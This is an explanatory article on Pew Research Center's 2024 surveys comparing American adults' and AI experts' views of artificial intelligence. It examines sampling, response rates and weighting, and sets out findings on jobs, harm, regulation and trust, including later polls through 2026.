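# Colleen McClain and Pew's Surveys of Public and Expert Attitudes to AI

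## Who Colleen McClain is and how the two surveys were made

Colleen McClain is a senior researcher at Pew Research Center, a polling and social research organisation in Washington, D.C. McClain specialises in the internet and technology, and Pew's staff page lists recent work on chatbots, data centers, TikTok, online communities and children's screen time. McClain has a master's degree in survey methodology from the University of Michigan, according to *Colleen McClain*, a short biography from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI).

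Colleen McClain is the first-named author of *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which Pew published in April 2025. The other authors were Brian Kennedy, Jeffrey Gottfried, Monica Anderson and Giancarlo Pasquini, and some twenty more Pew researchers and methodologists helped. The team put largely the same questions to American adults and to people who work on AI. The experts were far more hopeful, with 56% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. McClain has since written about later surveys of American opinion on AI, including in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

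Pew calls itself a "nonpartisan, nonadvocacy fact tank" and takes no policy positions. Its parent body, The Pew Charitable Trusts, is its main funder. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), published eighteen months after McClain's report, includes the same statement. So when most respondents to a Pew survey favour something, neither McClain nor Pew is recommending it. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a poll's quality depends partly on whether its sponsor has a stake in the answer. Such independence guards against slanted questions but does not affect who chooses to reply, which is the harder problem here.

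Kennedy explained the reasons for the comparison in a Pew Research Center interview, *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*. Pew began a multiyear programme of surveys on AI in 2021 and had already asked Americans about driverless cars and the use of algorithms in hiring. For the new study, the team also wanted to hear from people who develop AI or study its uses and consequences, and to learn where they and the public agreed and disagreed.

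### The survey of the public

Pew surveyed 5,410 adults between 12 and 18 August 2024, all from its American Trends Panel, a standing group of U.S. adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Since 2018 Pew has recruited members by mailing a letter with an incentive to a random sample of households from the U.S. Postal Service's delivery file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. The adult with the next birthday takes part, so the household doesn't pick its most willing member. Nearly every U.S. adult has some chance of selection, and nobody can join just by volunteering. Pew recruited members before 2018 through random calls to landlines and mobile phones.

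For this survey Pew sampled 5,961 panel members. It included every Hispanic man, non-Hispanic Black man and non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel, because more interviews give more precise estimates for small groups. It sampled the rest at rates meant to mirror the population. SSRS, a survey firm, ran the interviews in English and Spanish, 5,195 online and 215 by telephone, and paid each respondent between $5 and $15, with the higher sums going to people from groups that seldom answer surveys. Pew discarded five completed questionnaires after checks for careless answering, such as always choosing the first option.

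A response rate is the share of people eligible or possibly eligible for a survey who completed it. Here 5,410 of 5,961 people did so, or 91%. That figure describes people who had already agreed to take surveys, though, and most of those whom Pew first approached never got that far. McClain and colleagues therefore also gave a cumulative rate of 3%, the product of four steps:

0.11 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.91 ≈ 0.03

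Out of 1,000 people whom Pew tried to recruit over the years, about 110 (11%) answered the recruitment survey. About 80 of these (73%) agreed to join the panel, and 32 of the 80 (40%) were still active members in August 2024. Of those 32, 29 (91%) completed the survey, so nearly all the loss came before anyone saw a question about AI. These numbers are illustrative, since the percentages pool several years of recruitment and no single batch of recruits followed them exactly.

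A survey with a low cumulative response rate can still be accurate, but its results depend heavily on weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. Each panel member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of having been recruited. Pew adjusts these weights until the panel matches national figures, corrects for any group it deliberately over-sampled, and then adjusts again among the people who completed the survey. It then trims the most extreme weights to keep a few people from swinging a result. The national figures come mainly from government surveys and cover age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, voter registration and volunteering. Pew's own reference survey supplies figures for party affiliation, religion and how often people use the internet.

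Weighting by internet use matters more than usual here, because a panel that answers mostly online could otherwise contain too many people who are comfortable with technology. But weighting by age, education, party and internet use can't reveal whether people who join panels think differently about AI from people with the same traits who ignore the invitation letter.

Pew gave a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. This is the range within which a result would be expected to vary by the chance of who was drawn, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, the formula is

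margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

With 5,410 people, that comes to 1.3 points. Pew's figure is higher because unequal weights reduce precision. Smaller groups have wider margins, such as 4.1 points for the 763 respondents under 30.

### The survey of experts

The public survey began from a list of almost every address in the country. No similar list exists of people who work on AI, so Pew had to build one, and how it did so determined who counted as an expert. Pew defined AI experts as people living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who were authors or presenters at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024.

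The team chose the conferences with outside advisers and aimed for breadth. The technical conferences included two of the best known, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Business events included Ai4, The AI Summit New York and the AI in Finance Summit. Conferences on ethics and social effects included FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and a conference on AI, ethics and society. Others covered government and health care. Kennedy told Pew Research Center's interviewer that the team worried about missing women and Black and Hispanic experts, who are scarce in computing jobs. The team therefore included affinity groups that meet at NeurIPS, such as Black in AI and Women in ML.

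Researchers then listed every author in the published proceedings, or every speaker where a conference had no proceedings. They removed people whose employer or email address placed them abroad and checked doubtful cases on LinkedIn and personal websites. That left 8,377 names. With the help of an email finder service they obtained addresses for 7,933 of them, and they invited all 7,933. (Yam spoke on 80,000 Hours of having invited 1,000 experts, but that is roughly the number who finished the survey.)

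Pew first sent 600 invitations on 14 and 15 August 2024 but got very few completed surveys back. The team paused until the autumn term had begun, when academics might be easier to reach, and rewrote the invitation to make it more appealing and stress the importance of the topic. On 20 September it ran an experiment on 400 people, offering a random half of them a $25 gift card for completing the survey. After seeing the results, Pew offered the card to everyone. Pew launched the full survey on 3 October and sent three reminders before closing it on 31 October.

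A total of 1,013 experts completed the survey. Another 6,850 never logged on, 41 refused or stopped partway, and 444 never received an invitation because Pew could not find an address for them. Two opening questions screened out 29 people by asking whether their work or research related "in any way" to AI and whether they lived in the United States. The response rate was 12%, or about 13% excluding those Pew could not contact.

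That is ordinary for this kind of survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which also found AI researchers through conference papers, got responses from 582 people, 6.2% of those who received the invitation. According to *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a recurring survey of people who publish at machine learning conferences, has a response rate of 15% to 17%.

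The experts' 12%, compared with the public's 3%, does not make the expert survey the sounder of the two. The public sample started from a random draw, and Pew could compare the people who answered with Census Bureau data on the whole country. Pew could not do this for experts, because nobody has a reliable count of how many AI experts live in the United States, or of what share are women, students or company employees. Without such figures, Pew could not tell which respondents to count more or less, so it counted everyone equally. McClain and colleagues say, and repeat beneath their charts, that the expert results represent only the experts who responded.

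They nonetheless give a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points for the expert sample, which is what the formula above yields for 1,013 people. That formula is meant for random samples, but Pew invited every expert it could find, and most did not reply. The margin therefore leaves out any error caused by some kinds of experts replying more often than others. Suppose that half of all AI experts are enthusiasts, and that 16% of the enthusiasts answer the survey but only 8% of the rest do. The response rate would be 12%, as it was in reality, and two thirds of the respondents would be enthusiasts. The survey would overstate the enthusiasts' share by 17 points, while the calculated margin would still be about 3 points.

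There is no evidence that this happened, and the bias could run the other way if worried experts were more eager to respond. An invitation that stresses the topic's importance may attract people with strong views of either kind. A gap of a few points between experts and the public therefore means little, but responses would have to be very lopsided to produce a 39-point gap, like the one between 56% and 17%, on their own.

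The margin of error is also wider for some questions. To keep the survey to about ten minutes, Pew split two long lists of items, one on areas of life that AI may affect and one on particular occupations, between random halves of each sample. Only 529 or 484 experts answered each item, so the margin for experts on these items is slightly above 4 points.

### Who the experts were

The respondents were mostly male, young, highly educated and academic. McClain and colleagues give this profile:

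| Characteristic | Share of the 1,013 experts |
|---|---|
| Men / women | 74% / 21% |
| Asian / White / Hispanic / Black | 50% / 32% / 5% / 2% |
| Aged 18–29 / 30–44 / 45 and over | 40% / 39% / 15% |
| Postgraduate education | 86% |
| Current students | 40% |
| Working at a college or university | 66% |
| Working at a private company or business | 21% |
| Less than ten years in the field | 68% |

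The sample probably leans academic partly because conference proceedings name every author of every paper, including doctoral students, while trade events add only their speakers to the list. Yam made a similar point to 80,000 Hours and added that a young sample is roughly what one would expect in a young field. Yam also observed that the experts work in the field they are judging, and that people who thought it harmful may have left or never entered.

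Pew tried to reach Black and Hispanic experts, but too few responded for it to report their views separately. Too few experts who worked in government, at nonprofits or for themselves responded as well. Pew attributes the small number of Black and Hispanic experts to the make-up of the field, but notes that the choice of conferences and who responded may also have shaped the sample.

The expert survey cannot show what the people who build the most advanced systems at the leading AI companies think, or whether they differ from other experts, although many readers will have this group in mind when they hear "AI experts". In its published questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2025) asked working experts only for a broad type of workplace, such as a private company, a university or government, and not for an employer's name or a job title. An engineer who trains large models and a bank manager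 who gave a talk on fraud detection would both be counted among the 21% at private companies, about 210 people.

The public survey briefly described AI to respondents as technology "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures, but the expert survey gave no such definition. Most of the experts' answers must also have come weeks after the public's, since so few arrived in August. These differences look minor compared with who replied, because both surveys closed before the November 2024 elections and most shared questions had identical wording.

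### The interviews

To learn the reasons behind the experts' answers, Pew and SSRS also conducted 30 interviews with experts who had taken the survey, between 18 October and 26 November 2024. At the end of the questionnaire, 57% of respondents had said they were willing to be interviewed. Each interview took about half an hour on Zoom, and the expert received $100. The moderators asked about AI's effects on society, bias, regulation, and whose views AI designers represent.

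Pew chose the interviewees for balance: 15 men, 14 women and one person who answered "some other way". It interviewed seven or eight experts from each of four groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. It also matched moderators and experts by race or ethnicity. Black experts made up nearly a quarter of the interviewees but 2% of the survey respondents, so the interviews let people whose answers barely affect the overall percentages explain their views in their own words. Four researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and picked quotations to illustrate the themes, without fact-checking what the experts said. The interviews help explain why a particular expert is hopeful or worried, but Pew interviewed too few people, and selected them too deliberately, to estimate how common any view is among AI experts in general or among Black, Hispanic or female experts.

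## Where experts and the public disagree

McClain and colleagues found that experts were more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on the country, on work and on their own lives. The table shows the main results, all from 2024. The last column gives the share of the public who answered "not sure", where Pew offered that choice.

| What Pew asked about | Answer | Experts | Public | Public "not sure" |
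|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of AI on the U.S. over the next 20 years | Very or somewhat positive | 56% | 17% | 16% |
| Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% | Not offered |
| Whether AI is more likely to harm or benefit you | Benefit | 76% | 24% | 33% |
| Impact on how people do their jobs, next 20 years | Very or somewhat positive | 73% | 23% | 13% |
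| Impact on medical care, next 20 years | Very or somewhat positive | 84% | 44% | 17% |
| Number of jobs in the U.S., next 20 years | Fewer | 39% | 64% | 16% |
| Number of jobs for truck drivers, next 20 years | Fewer | 62% | 33% | 21% |
| Concern about AI leading to job loss | Extremely or very concerned | 25% | 56% | Not offered |
| Whether you would ever trust AI to make important decisions for you | Yes | 51% | 13% | 23% |
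| AI causing major harm to humans, next 20 years | Extremely or very likely | 20% | 35% | 14% |
| AI thinking on its own, next 20 years | Extremely or very likely | 25% | 40% | 14% |

In the public survey, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, 35% expected a negative effect, and 33% expected good and bad in equal measure. Experts were more positive and held their view more strongly, with 25% choosing "very positive", compared with 4% of the public.

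Unsure Americans do not account for the gap either. If all of them had answered "positive", the public's share would have risen only to 33%. A third of the public was unsure about personal benefit, and counting all of them as expecting to benefit would raise the public's share to 57%, still well below the experts' 76%.

Experts were also more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the economy (69% v 21%), schools (61% v 24%) and arts and entertainment (48% v 20%). Among experts, 74% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, but only 22% thought the same about making them happier. Among the public, the figures were 17% and 6%.

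### Jobs

Among experts, 39% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 33% expected little difference and 19% expected more jobs. Only 5% of the public expected more.

The two groups gave more similar answers when Pew asked about particular occupations. In each group 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and nearly equal shares did for journalists (60% of experts, 59% of the public) and software engineers (50% v 48%). The public was gloomier about teachers (31% of experts, 43% of the public) and doctors (18% v 28%), and experts were gloomier about lawyers (38% v 23%).

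Experts and the public disagreed most about truck drivers, with experts more pessimistic. One expert told Pew's interviewers that truck drivers would probably be gone in 10 or 20 years, and that AI might create ten jobs while removing a thousand. Among the public, 42% thought AI would make little difference to truckers. A likely reason for the disagreement is that many more experts thought AI could already drive well.

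An expert could expect losses in several occupations without expecting fewer jobs overall, if new kinds of work replaced the old. At least 14% of the experts surveyed must also have expected fewer jobs without being highly concerned about job loss, since 39% expected fewer jobs and only 25% were highly concerned. Among the public the two shares were closer, at 64% and 56%. So the groups probably disagreed about how bad job losses would be, as well as about how likely they were.

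### What AI could do in 2024

Pew also named eight tasks and asked whether AI "today" would do each one better, worse or about as well as people who do it for a living. Experts were more likely than the public to say AI would do better at driving (51% v 19%), customer service (42% v 19%), deciding who gets a loan (41% v 19%) and medical diagnosis (41% v 26%).

However, experts were more likely than the public to say that AI would write a worse song (62% v 43%) and a worse news story (47% v 41%). Few in either group thought it would write a better song (16% v 14%). Between 16% and 29% of the public were unsure about each task, so part of the difference is that experts had firmer opinions.

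These judgments are about the AI systems of 2024. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added AI-written reviews of submitted papers to the human ones. Participants who answered a survey said the AI had done more than they expected it could, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that they often preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy.

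### Major harm and independent thought

Two of Pew's questions come close to the debate about whether advanced AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Pew asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" and to "think on its own" over the next 20 years. The public was more inclined than the experts to expect both. Among experts, 46% thought major harm was unlikely, compared with 18% of the public, and 48% thought AI was unlikely to think on its own. An earlier comparison, cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), similarly found that U.S. voters rated society-wide risks from AI as both more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

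Neither question measures belief in extinction or loss of control. Pew did not define "major harm", so one respondent might have pictured mass unemployment, another widespread fraud and a third the end of humanity. The wording also does not specify whether the harm comes from AI acting against people's wishes or from people misusing it.

The answer scale, which runs from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely", also hides small chances of disaster. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably tick "not too likely". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In one version, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction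 or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. An expert could therefore belong to the optimistic 56% of Pew's experts and still take the risk of extinction seriously. These researchers answered a year before Pew's experts. The organisers ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

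"Think on its own" is just as open to interpretation. It could mean solving unfamiliar problems, acting without instructions or being conscious, and none of these determines whether people could still switch the system off. When researchers define their terms, the gap can disappear. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked AI researchers and U.S. adults when AI would be able to experience the world from its own point of view, including feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median respondent in each group thought this was 50% likely by 2050, and the groups' overall forecasts did not differ significantly. Some of the 15-point gap in Pew's survey may therefore come from experts and the public understanding "think" differently.

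### Whether the gap comes from who the experts were

Most of the experts were men, and male experts were much more hopeful than female ones:

| Answer | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the U.S. will be positive | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
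| Would one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% | 18% | 9% |

Men in the expert sample were also more likely than women to expect AI to have a positive effect on schools (68% v 42%), the environment (43% v 18%) and medical care (89% v 72%). The two groups were similarly concerned about job loss.

The calculations that follow use Pew's published figures, but Pew did not make them. If half the experts had been women, the share expecting a positive effect on the country would have been about 50%:

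(63% + 36%) / 2 ≈ 50%

The surplus of men among the experts surveyed explains about 6 of the 39 points between experts and the public. The figure for female experts alone would still be 36%, well above the 22% for men in the public.

Other traits of the sample matter less, or work in the opposite direction. Age made almost no difference among experts. Those at private companies were more positive than those at universities (63% v 55%), so a less academic sample would probably have widened the gap. Half the experts were Asian, and in the public survey English-speaking Asian adults were unusually hopeful, at 31%. Giving the public the same racial and ethnic mix as the experts would raise the public's figure from 17% to about 24%. Education is harder to rule out, because most of the experts had postgraduate training and Pew's table of public answers to this question covers gender, age and race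 but not education.

The larger worry is the 88% of people on Pew's list who did not complete the survey. Suppose that everyone on the list, taken together, was no more hopeful than the public. The share of hopeful people among those who did not answer, *x*, would then have to satisfy

0.12 × 56% + 0.88 × *x* = 17%

which gives *x* ≈ 12%. People who work on AI but skipped the survey would have to be gloomier about it than the average American, and about as gloomy as women in the public. That is hard to believe. A smaller bias is easier to imagine: if 34% of the people who did not answer were hopeful, slightly fewer than among the female experts who did, the gap would shrink by half.

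Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in their own survey of AI researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is mildly reassuring, but like weighting, such a check can miss differences of opinion between people with the same traits. Pew's data are therefore good evidence that experts were more hopeful than the public, but much weaker evidence that the difference was 39 points.

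### A later comparison, mostly in Europe

Loakman and Lin's *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, published in November 2026, found the same kind of gap, but with much less optimism in both groups. Its 2025 survey covered 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. Most respondents lived in Europe, and many of the rest in North America. In the survey, 33% of practitioners viewed AI's long-term impact favourably and 51% unfavourably, compared with 10% and 77% of the public.

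These figures do not show that experts lost faith in AI after Pew's survey. Loakman and Lin asked about "society" over roughly the next 10 years, while Pew asked about the United States over 20. Their five-point scale was labelled only at the ends, so it had no worded "equally positive and negative" option. They recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in one another's questionnaires. Of the public respondents, 30% worked in technology outside AI, although their answers did not differ significantly from the others'. Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for relying on a panel of regular survey-takers, but Pew drew its panel at random, while their own respondents volunteered.

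Even so, the practitioners' 33% is a reason not to treat 56% as the settled opinion of people who work on AI. With 76 respondents, the margin of error would be about 11 points even in a random sample, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 23-point difference. The country, the wording and the recruitment method could all have contributed. The gap between practitioners and the public appeared despite these changes, which strengthens the case that it is real, but the study is too small and informal to help estimate its size.

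### Whether experts know more or have more to gain

One explanation for the gap is that experts understand AI better. Almost all of Pew's experts had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, compared with about a third of U.S. adults. Experts also believed that the public encounters AI more often than the public reported, with 79% saying that Americans interact with it at least several times a day, while only 27% of Americans said they did. If the experts were right, many people were using AI without noticing, and perhaps without crediting it for things they liked.

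Familiarity with AI can't fully explain the disagreement, though. Among people who had used chatbots, 61% of experts found them extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public. Male and female experts both work on AI, yet they were 27 points apart on its effect on the country. Knowing how AI works also doesn't mean knowing how it will affect an economy. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, and their results support this. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

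The other explanation is that experts have more to gain. Loakman and Lin point out that many AI jobs pay well and that people in the field may advance faster if AI develops quickly, while other workers fear being replaced. They raise this possible conflict of interest when discussing copyright, where 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train AI on public material without explicit consent. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* compared 330 Americans with 100 people on *Time* magazine's list of influential figures in AI, and found that the academics and non-billionaires on the list held views closer to the public's. But it took the influential figures' views from magazine interviews, where people may say what suits their position.

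Pew's results give this explanation limited support. Experts at companies were only 8 points more positive than those at universities, a gap barely larger than chance would produce in samples of this size. Half the experts expected fewer jobs for software engineers, an occupation close to their own. One expert Pew interviewed was excited about automating coding even though it competed with much of their own work.

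The two explanations can also both be true. An AI researcher who expects to benefit and a cashier who expects to be harmed may each be right about themselves, in which case the gap between 76% and 24% does not reflect a disagreement about facts. Even people who share a forecast can differ over what to do about it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the public and the researchers had similar expectations about when AI would have experiences of its own, but 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers.

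Pew's survey can't separate the effects of knowledge and self-interest because its experts have more of both than the public. Pew did not test what respondents knew about AI, and the published results do not show how much each expert's income depends on AI. Separating the two effects would require surveying people who have one without the other, such as specialists with no career or money at stake, or workers outside the field who stand to gain from AI but know little about it.

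## Where they agree: shared worries, control, regulation and trust

Experts were optimistic about AI's effect on work and medicine, but only 11% expected it to have a positive effect on U.S. elections over the next 20 years, and only 18% on the news people get. The public's figures were 9% and 10%. A larger share of experts than of the public expected AI to harm elections (61% v 50%), but mainly because fewer experts were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, about two thirds of each group expected harm.

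McClain and colleagues did not ask how AI would affect elections, so respondents could have been thinking of faked videos, targeted advertising or misleading chatbots. One expert told Pew's interviewers that misinformation had always been a problem with technology, but that AI made it possible on a far larger scale.

Few people could have been judging from their own use of AI as voters, which was still uncommon two years later. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports that 8% of U.S. adults said they were doing this. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives a figure of 21% for using AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but this includes people who only planned to do so. The figure comes from a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the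 University of Chicago.

Experts and the public also had similar worries about false information and bias. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Similar shares, 35% of experts and 34% of the public, chose "extremely". In each group, 55% were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI.

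Most people in both groups were highly concerned about the use of AI to impersonate people, but 49% of the public were "extremely concerned", compared with 30% of experts. The groups differed more over whether AI would weaken connections between people, which highly concerned 57% of the public and 37% of experts. Experts worried less than the public about jobs and relationships, but the two groups were about equally worried about accuracy and bias.

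### Whose views AI designers consider

Pew asked how well the people who design AI programs take into account the experiences and views of six groups. In the table, "well" combines "very well" and "somewhat well", and "not well" combines "not too well" and "not at all well".

| Whose views | Experts: well | Experts: not well | Public: well | Public: not well | Public: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
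| Men | 75% | 8% | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| White adults | 73% | 7% | 40% | 20% | 39% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 28% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Women | 44% | 38% | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Black adults | 27% | 52% | 19% | 38% | 42% |
| Hispanic adults | 25% | 52% | 17% | 39% | 44% |

Experts and the public put groups in almost the same order for how well AI designers take their views into account, with men and White adults at the top and Black and Hispanic adults at the bottom. Excluding people who were unsure, about a third of each sample thought designers took Black adults' views into account well, compared with 90% of experts and 67% of the public for men's views. Experts therefore saw a wider gap between the best and worst represented groups.

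Female experts saw a much wider gap than male experts did in how well designers considered men's and women's views. Among female experts, 86% said designers considered men's views well and 27% said the same of women's views. Among male experts, the figures were 73% and 50%. If the sample had equal numbers of men and women, the share of experts who thought designers considered women's views well would fall from 44% to about 39%.

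Pew first asked the public the same question in November 2021. By 2024, the share answering "well" had fallen by roughly 6 to 9 points in every group, including men and White adults, while the share who were unsure had hardly changed. Because the fall was so general, it may be due more to declining trust in AI designers than to a growing belief that they favour some groups over others.

The question was about designers, but bias can also come from the data AI systems learn from. One expert told Pew that most of this data comes from the internet and over-represents wealthy Western countries, and that the resulting bias is unintentional. Another had asked an AI system for pictures of a Black family around a table and got images in which everyone was biracial. This expert thought designers who could not relate to such a family would amplify the problem. A more diverse team might spot such errors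 sooner, but it would still have to find better data or correct for flaws in the data it had.

### Control over AI in one's own life

In the 2024 surveys, 57% of experts and 55% of the public said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives. The two groups were less alike than these figures suggest. Experts were twice as likely as the public to be comfortable with the control they had (38% v 19%), while 26% of the public and 4% of experts were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, about 60% of experts and 74% of the public wanted more control.

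The public also felt less in control than experts did. Asked how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives, 59% of the public and 46% of experts answered "not too much" or "none". When Pew Research Center (2025) asked the public again in June 2025, the figure was 57%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Working in the AI industry did not seem to give experts more control. Similar shares of experts at universities (47%) and private companies (46%) felt they had little or none. But academics were more likely than those at companies to want more control (61% v 50%), and female experts were more likely to want it than male experts (67% v 54%).

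Pew did not specify what "more control" would involve. An expert in government told the interviewers that companies should let people opt out or correct anything that misrepresents them. Another expert, discussing face scans at airports, wondered whether travellers could really refuse and still make their flight. A settings menu would do little for those travellers. They would need a rule requiring the airport to offer an alternative to the scan. People who want more control could therefore want better products or more regulation, and Pew asked about regulation separately.

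### Regulation

Pew asked whether people were more concerned that the U.S. government would "go too far" or "not go far enough" in regulating the use of AI:

| More concerned that the government will | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Not go far enough | 56% | 58% |
| Go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Not sure | 16% | 21% |

These figures come from the topline, Pew's published table of exact question wordings and answers. The text of McClain and colleagues' report reverses the two "not sure" figures in one passage.

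Majorities of both parties, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, worried more about too little regulation than too much. These figures include independents who lean towards each party. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2023) had already reported that both parties were more concerned about too little regulation of chatbots than too much.

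The question shows whether people worry more about too much or too little regulation, but not which policies they support. Pew named no law, agency or type of AI. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants to ban the most powerful systems could both have answered "not go far enough". The question also offered no "about right" option, so people satisfied with existing rules had to say which worried them more, or that they were unsure. One expert at a nonprofit wanted limited regulation so that the United States could compete, but also thought it "wild" to have no guardrails.

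Pew's question also concerned what the government would do, not what it had done. Bevan (2026) misses this distinction in *To AI or Not To AI?*, reporting that 58% said the government had "not gone far enough". A person could think the government had done too little so far and still worry more about future overreach.

Other pollsters have since asked about regulation more directly and found similar results. In a survey that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center released six months before the 2026 midterm elections, nearly two thirds of respondents said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, the Miami Herald reported. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted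 more. Navigator also publishes advice on political messaging, so it is less detached from the issue than Pew, but the agreement between pollsters makes it unlikely that Pew's wording produced the majority it found.

Even when most people support regulation, they may want the government to pursue aims that conflict. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting technological innovation. A law that slowed the release of new systems might serve the first two aims at the expense of the third, and the poll doesn't show which aim people would give up.

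### Trust in government and companies

Most people in both groups worried about too little regulation, but most also doubted that the government could regulate well. In 2024, 53% of experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively. Similar shares (55% of experts and 59% of the public) lacked confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 7% of the public had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the government, and 8% had that much in companies.

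People can consistently want more regulation and doubt that the government can provide it. One academic told Pew's interviewers that regulation was very important, but that members of Congress, judging by their hearings, did not seem to understand AI at all and might not bring in enough people who did. In Navigator's poll, Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI.

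The agreement between experts and the public about companies depends heavily on which experts replied. Among those at colleges or universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 21 points between random samples of this size. Academics outnumbered company employees in the sample by about three to one, so their doubts dominate the overall figure. Counting the two sectors equally gives

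(60% + 39%) / 2 ≈ 50%

If company employees outnumbered academics by three to one instead, the figure would be about 44%, 15 points below the public's. The true ratio is unknown, so it is unclear whether most U.S. experts distrust AI companies. The finding about government depends less on the ratio, because the two sectors differed less (56% v 48%). Counting them equally gives 52%, almost the same as the published 53%.

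Company employees may be more confident because they see precautions that outsiders do not, or because they prefer to think well of their employers. But one employee told Pew that companies had "a ton of responsibility" and didn't give it enough weight when deciding what to pursue and how quickly to release it.

### How trust changed after the 2024 election

Pew repeated both confidence questions in a survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a report that McClain co-wrote, found a small overall change in trust in the government, but a reversal between the parties:

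| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government rose by 20 points while the share of Republicans fell by 9, so the shifts partly cancelled out in the total. The overall increase came from people with no confidence at all, whose share rose from 21% to 26%. Democrats and Republicans shifted in opposite directions on companies by nearly equal amounts, so the total stayed at 59%, though a 12-point gap opened between the parties.

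These changes are too large to be due to chance, as the margin of error for each party in 2026 was a little over 2 points. Pew changed its weighting between the surveys and began matching the sample to the 2024 presidential vote. That could have moved the totals slightly, but it could hardly have produced a 20-point change among Democrats.

Pew conducted its 2024 surveys before the November election, when Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president. By February 2026, Donald Trump, a Republican, had been president for a year. In both years, supporters of the president's party had more confidence in the government than their opponents did, which suggests that many people were partly judging whoever was in charge.

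An earlier Pew survey supports this reading. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. By contrast, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Pew asked about trust in "the U.S." rather than confidence in its government, so the percentages are not comparable with those from 2024. Still, Republicans already trusted the U.S. more than Democrats did early in Trump's term.

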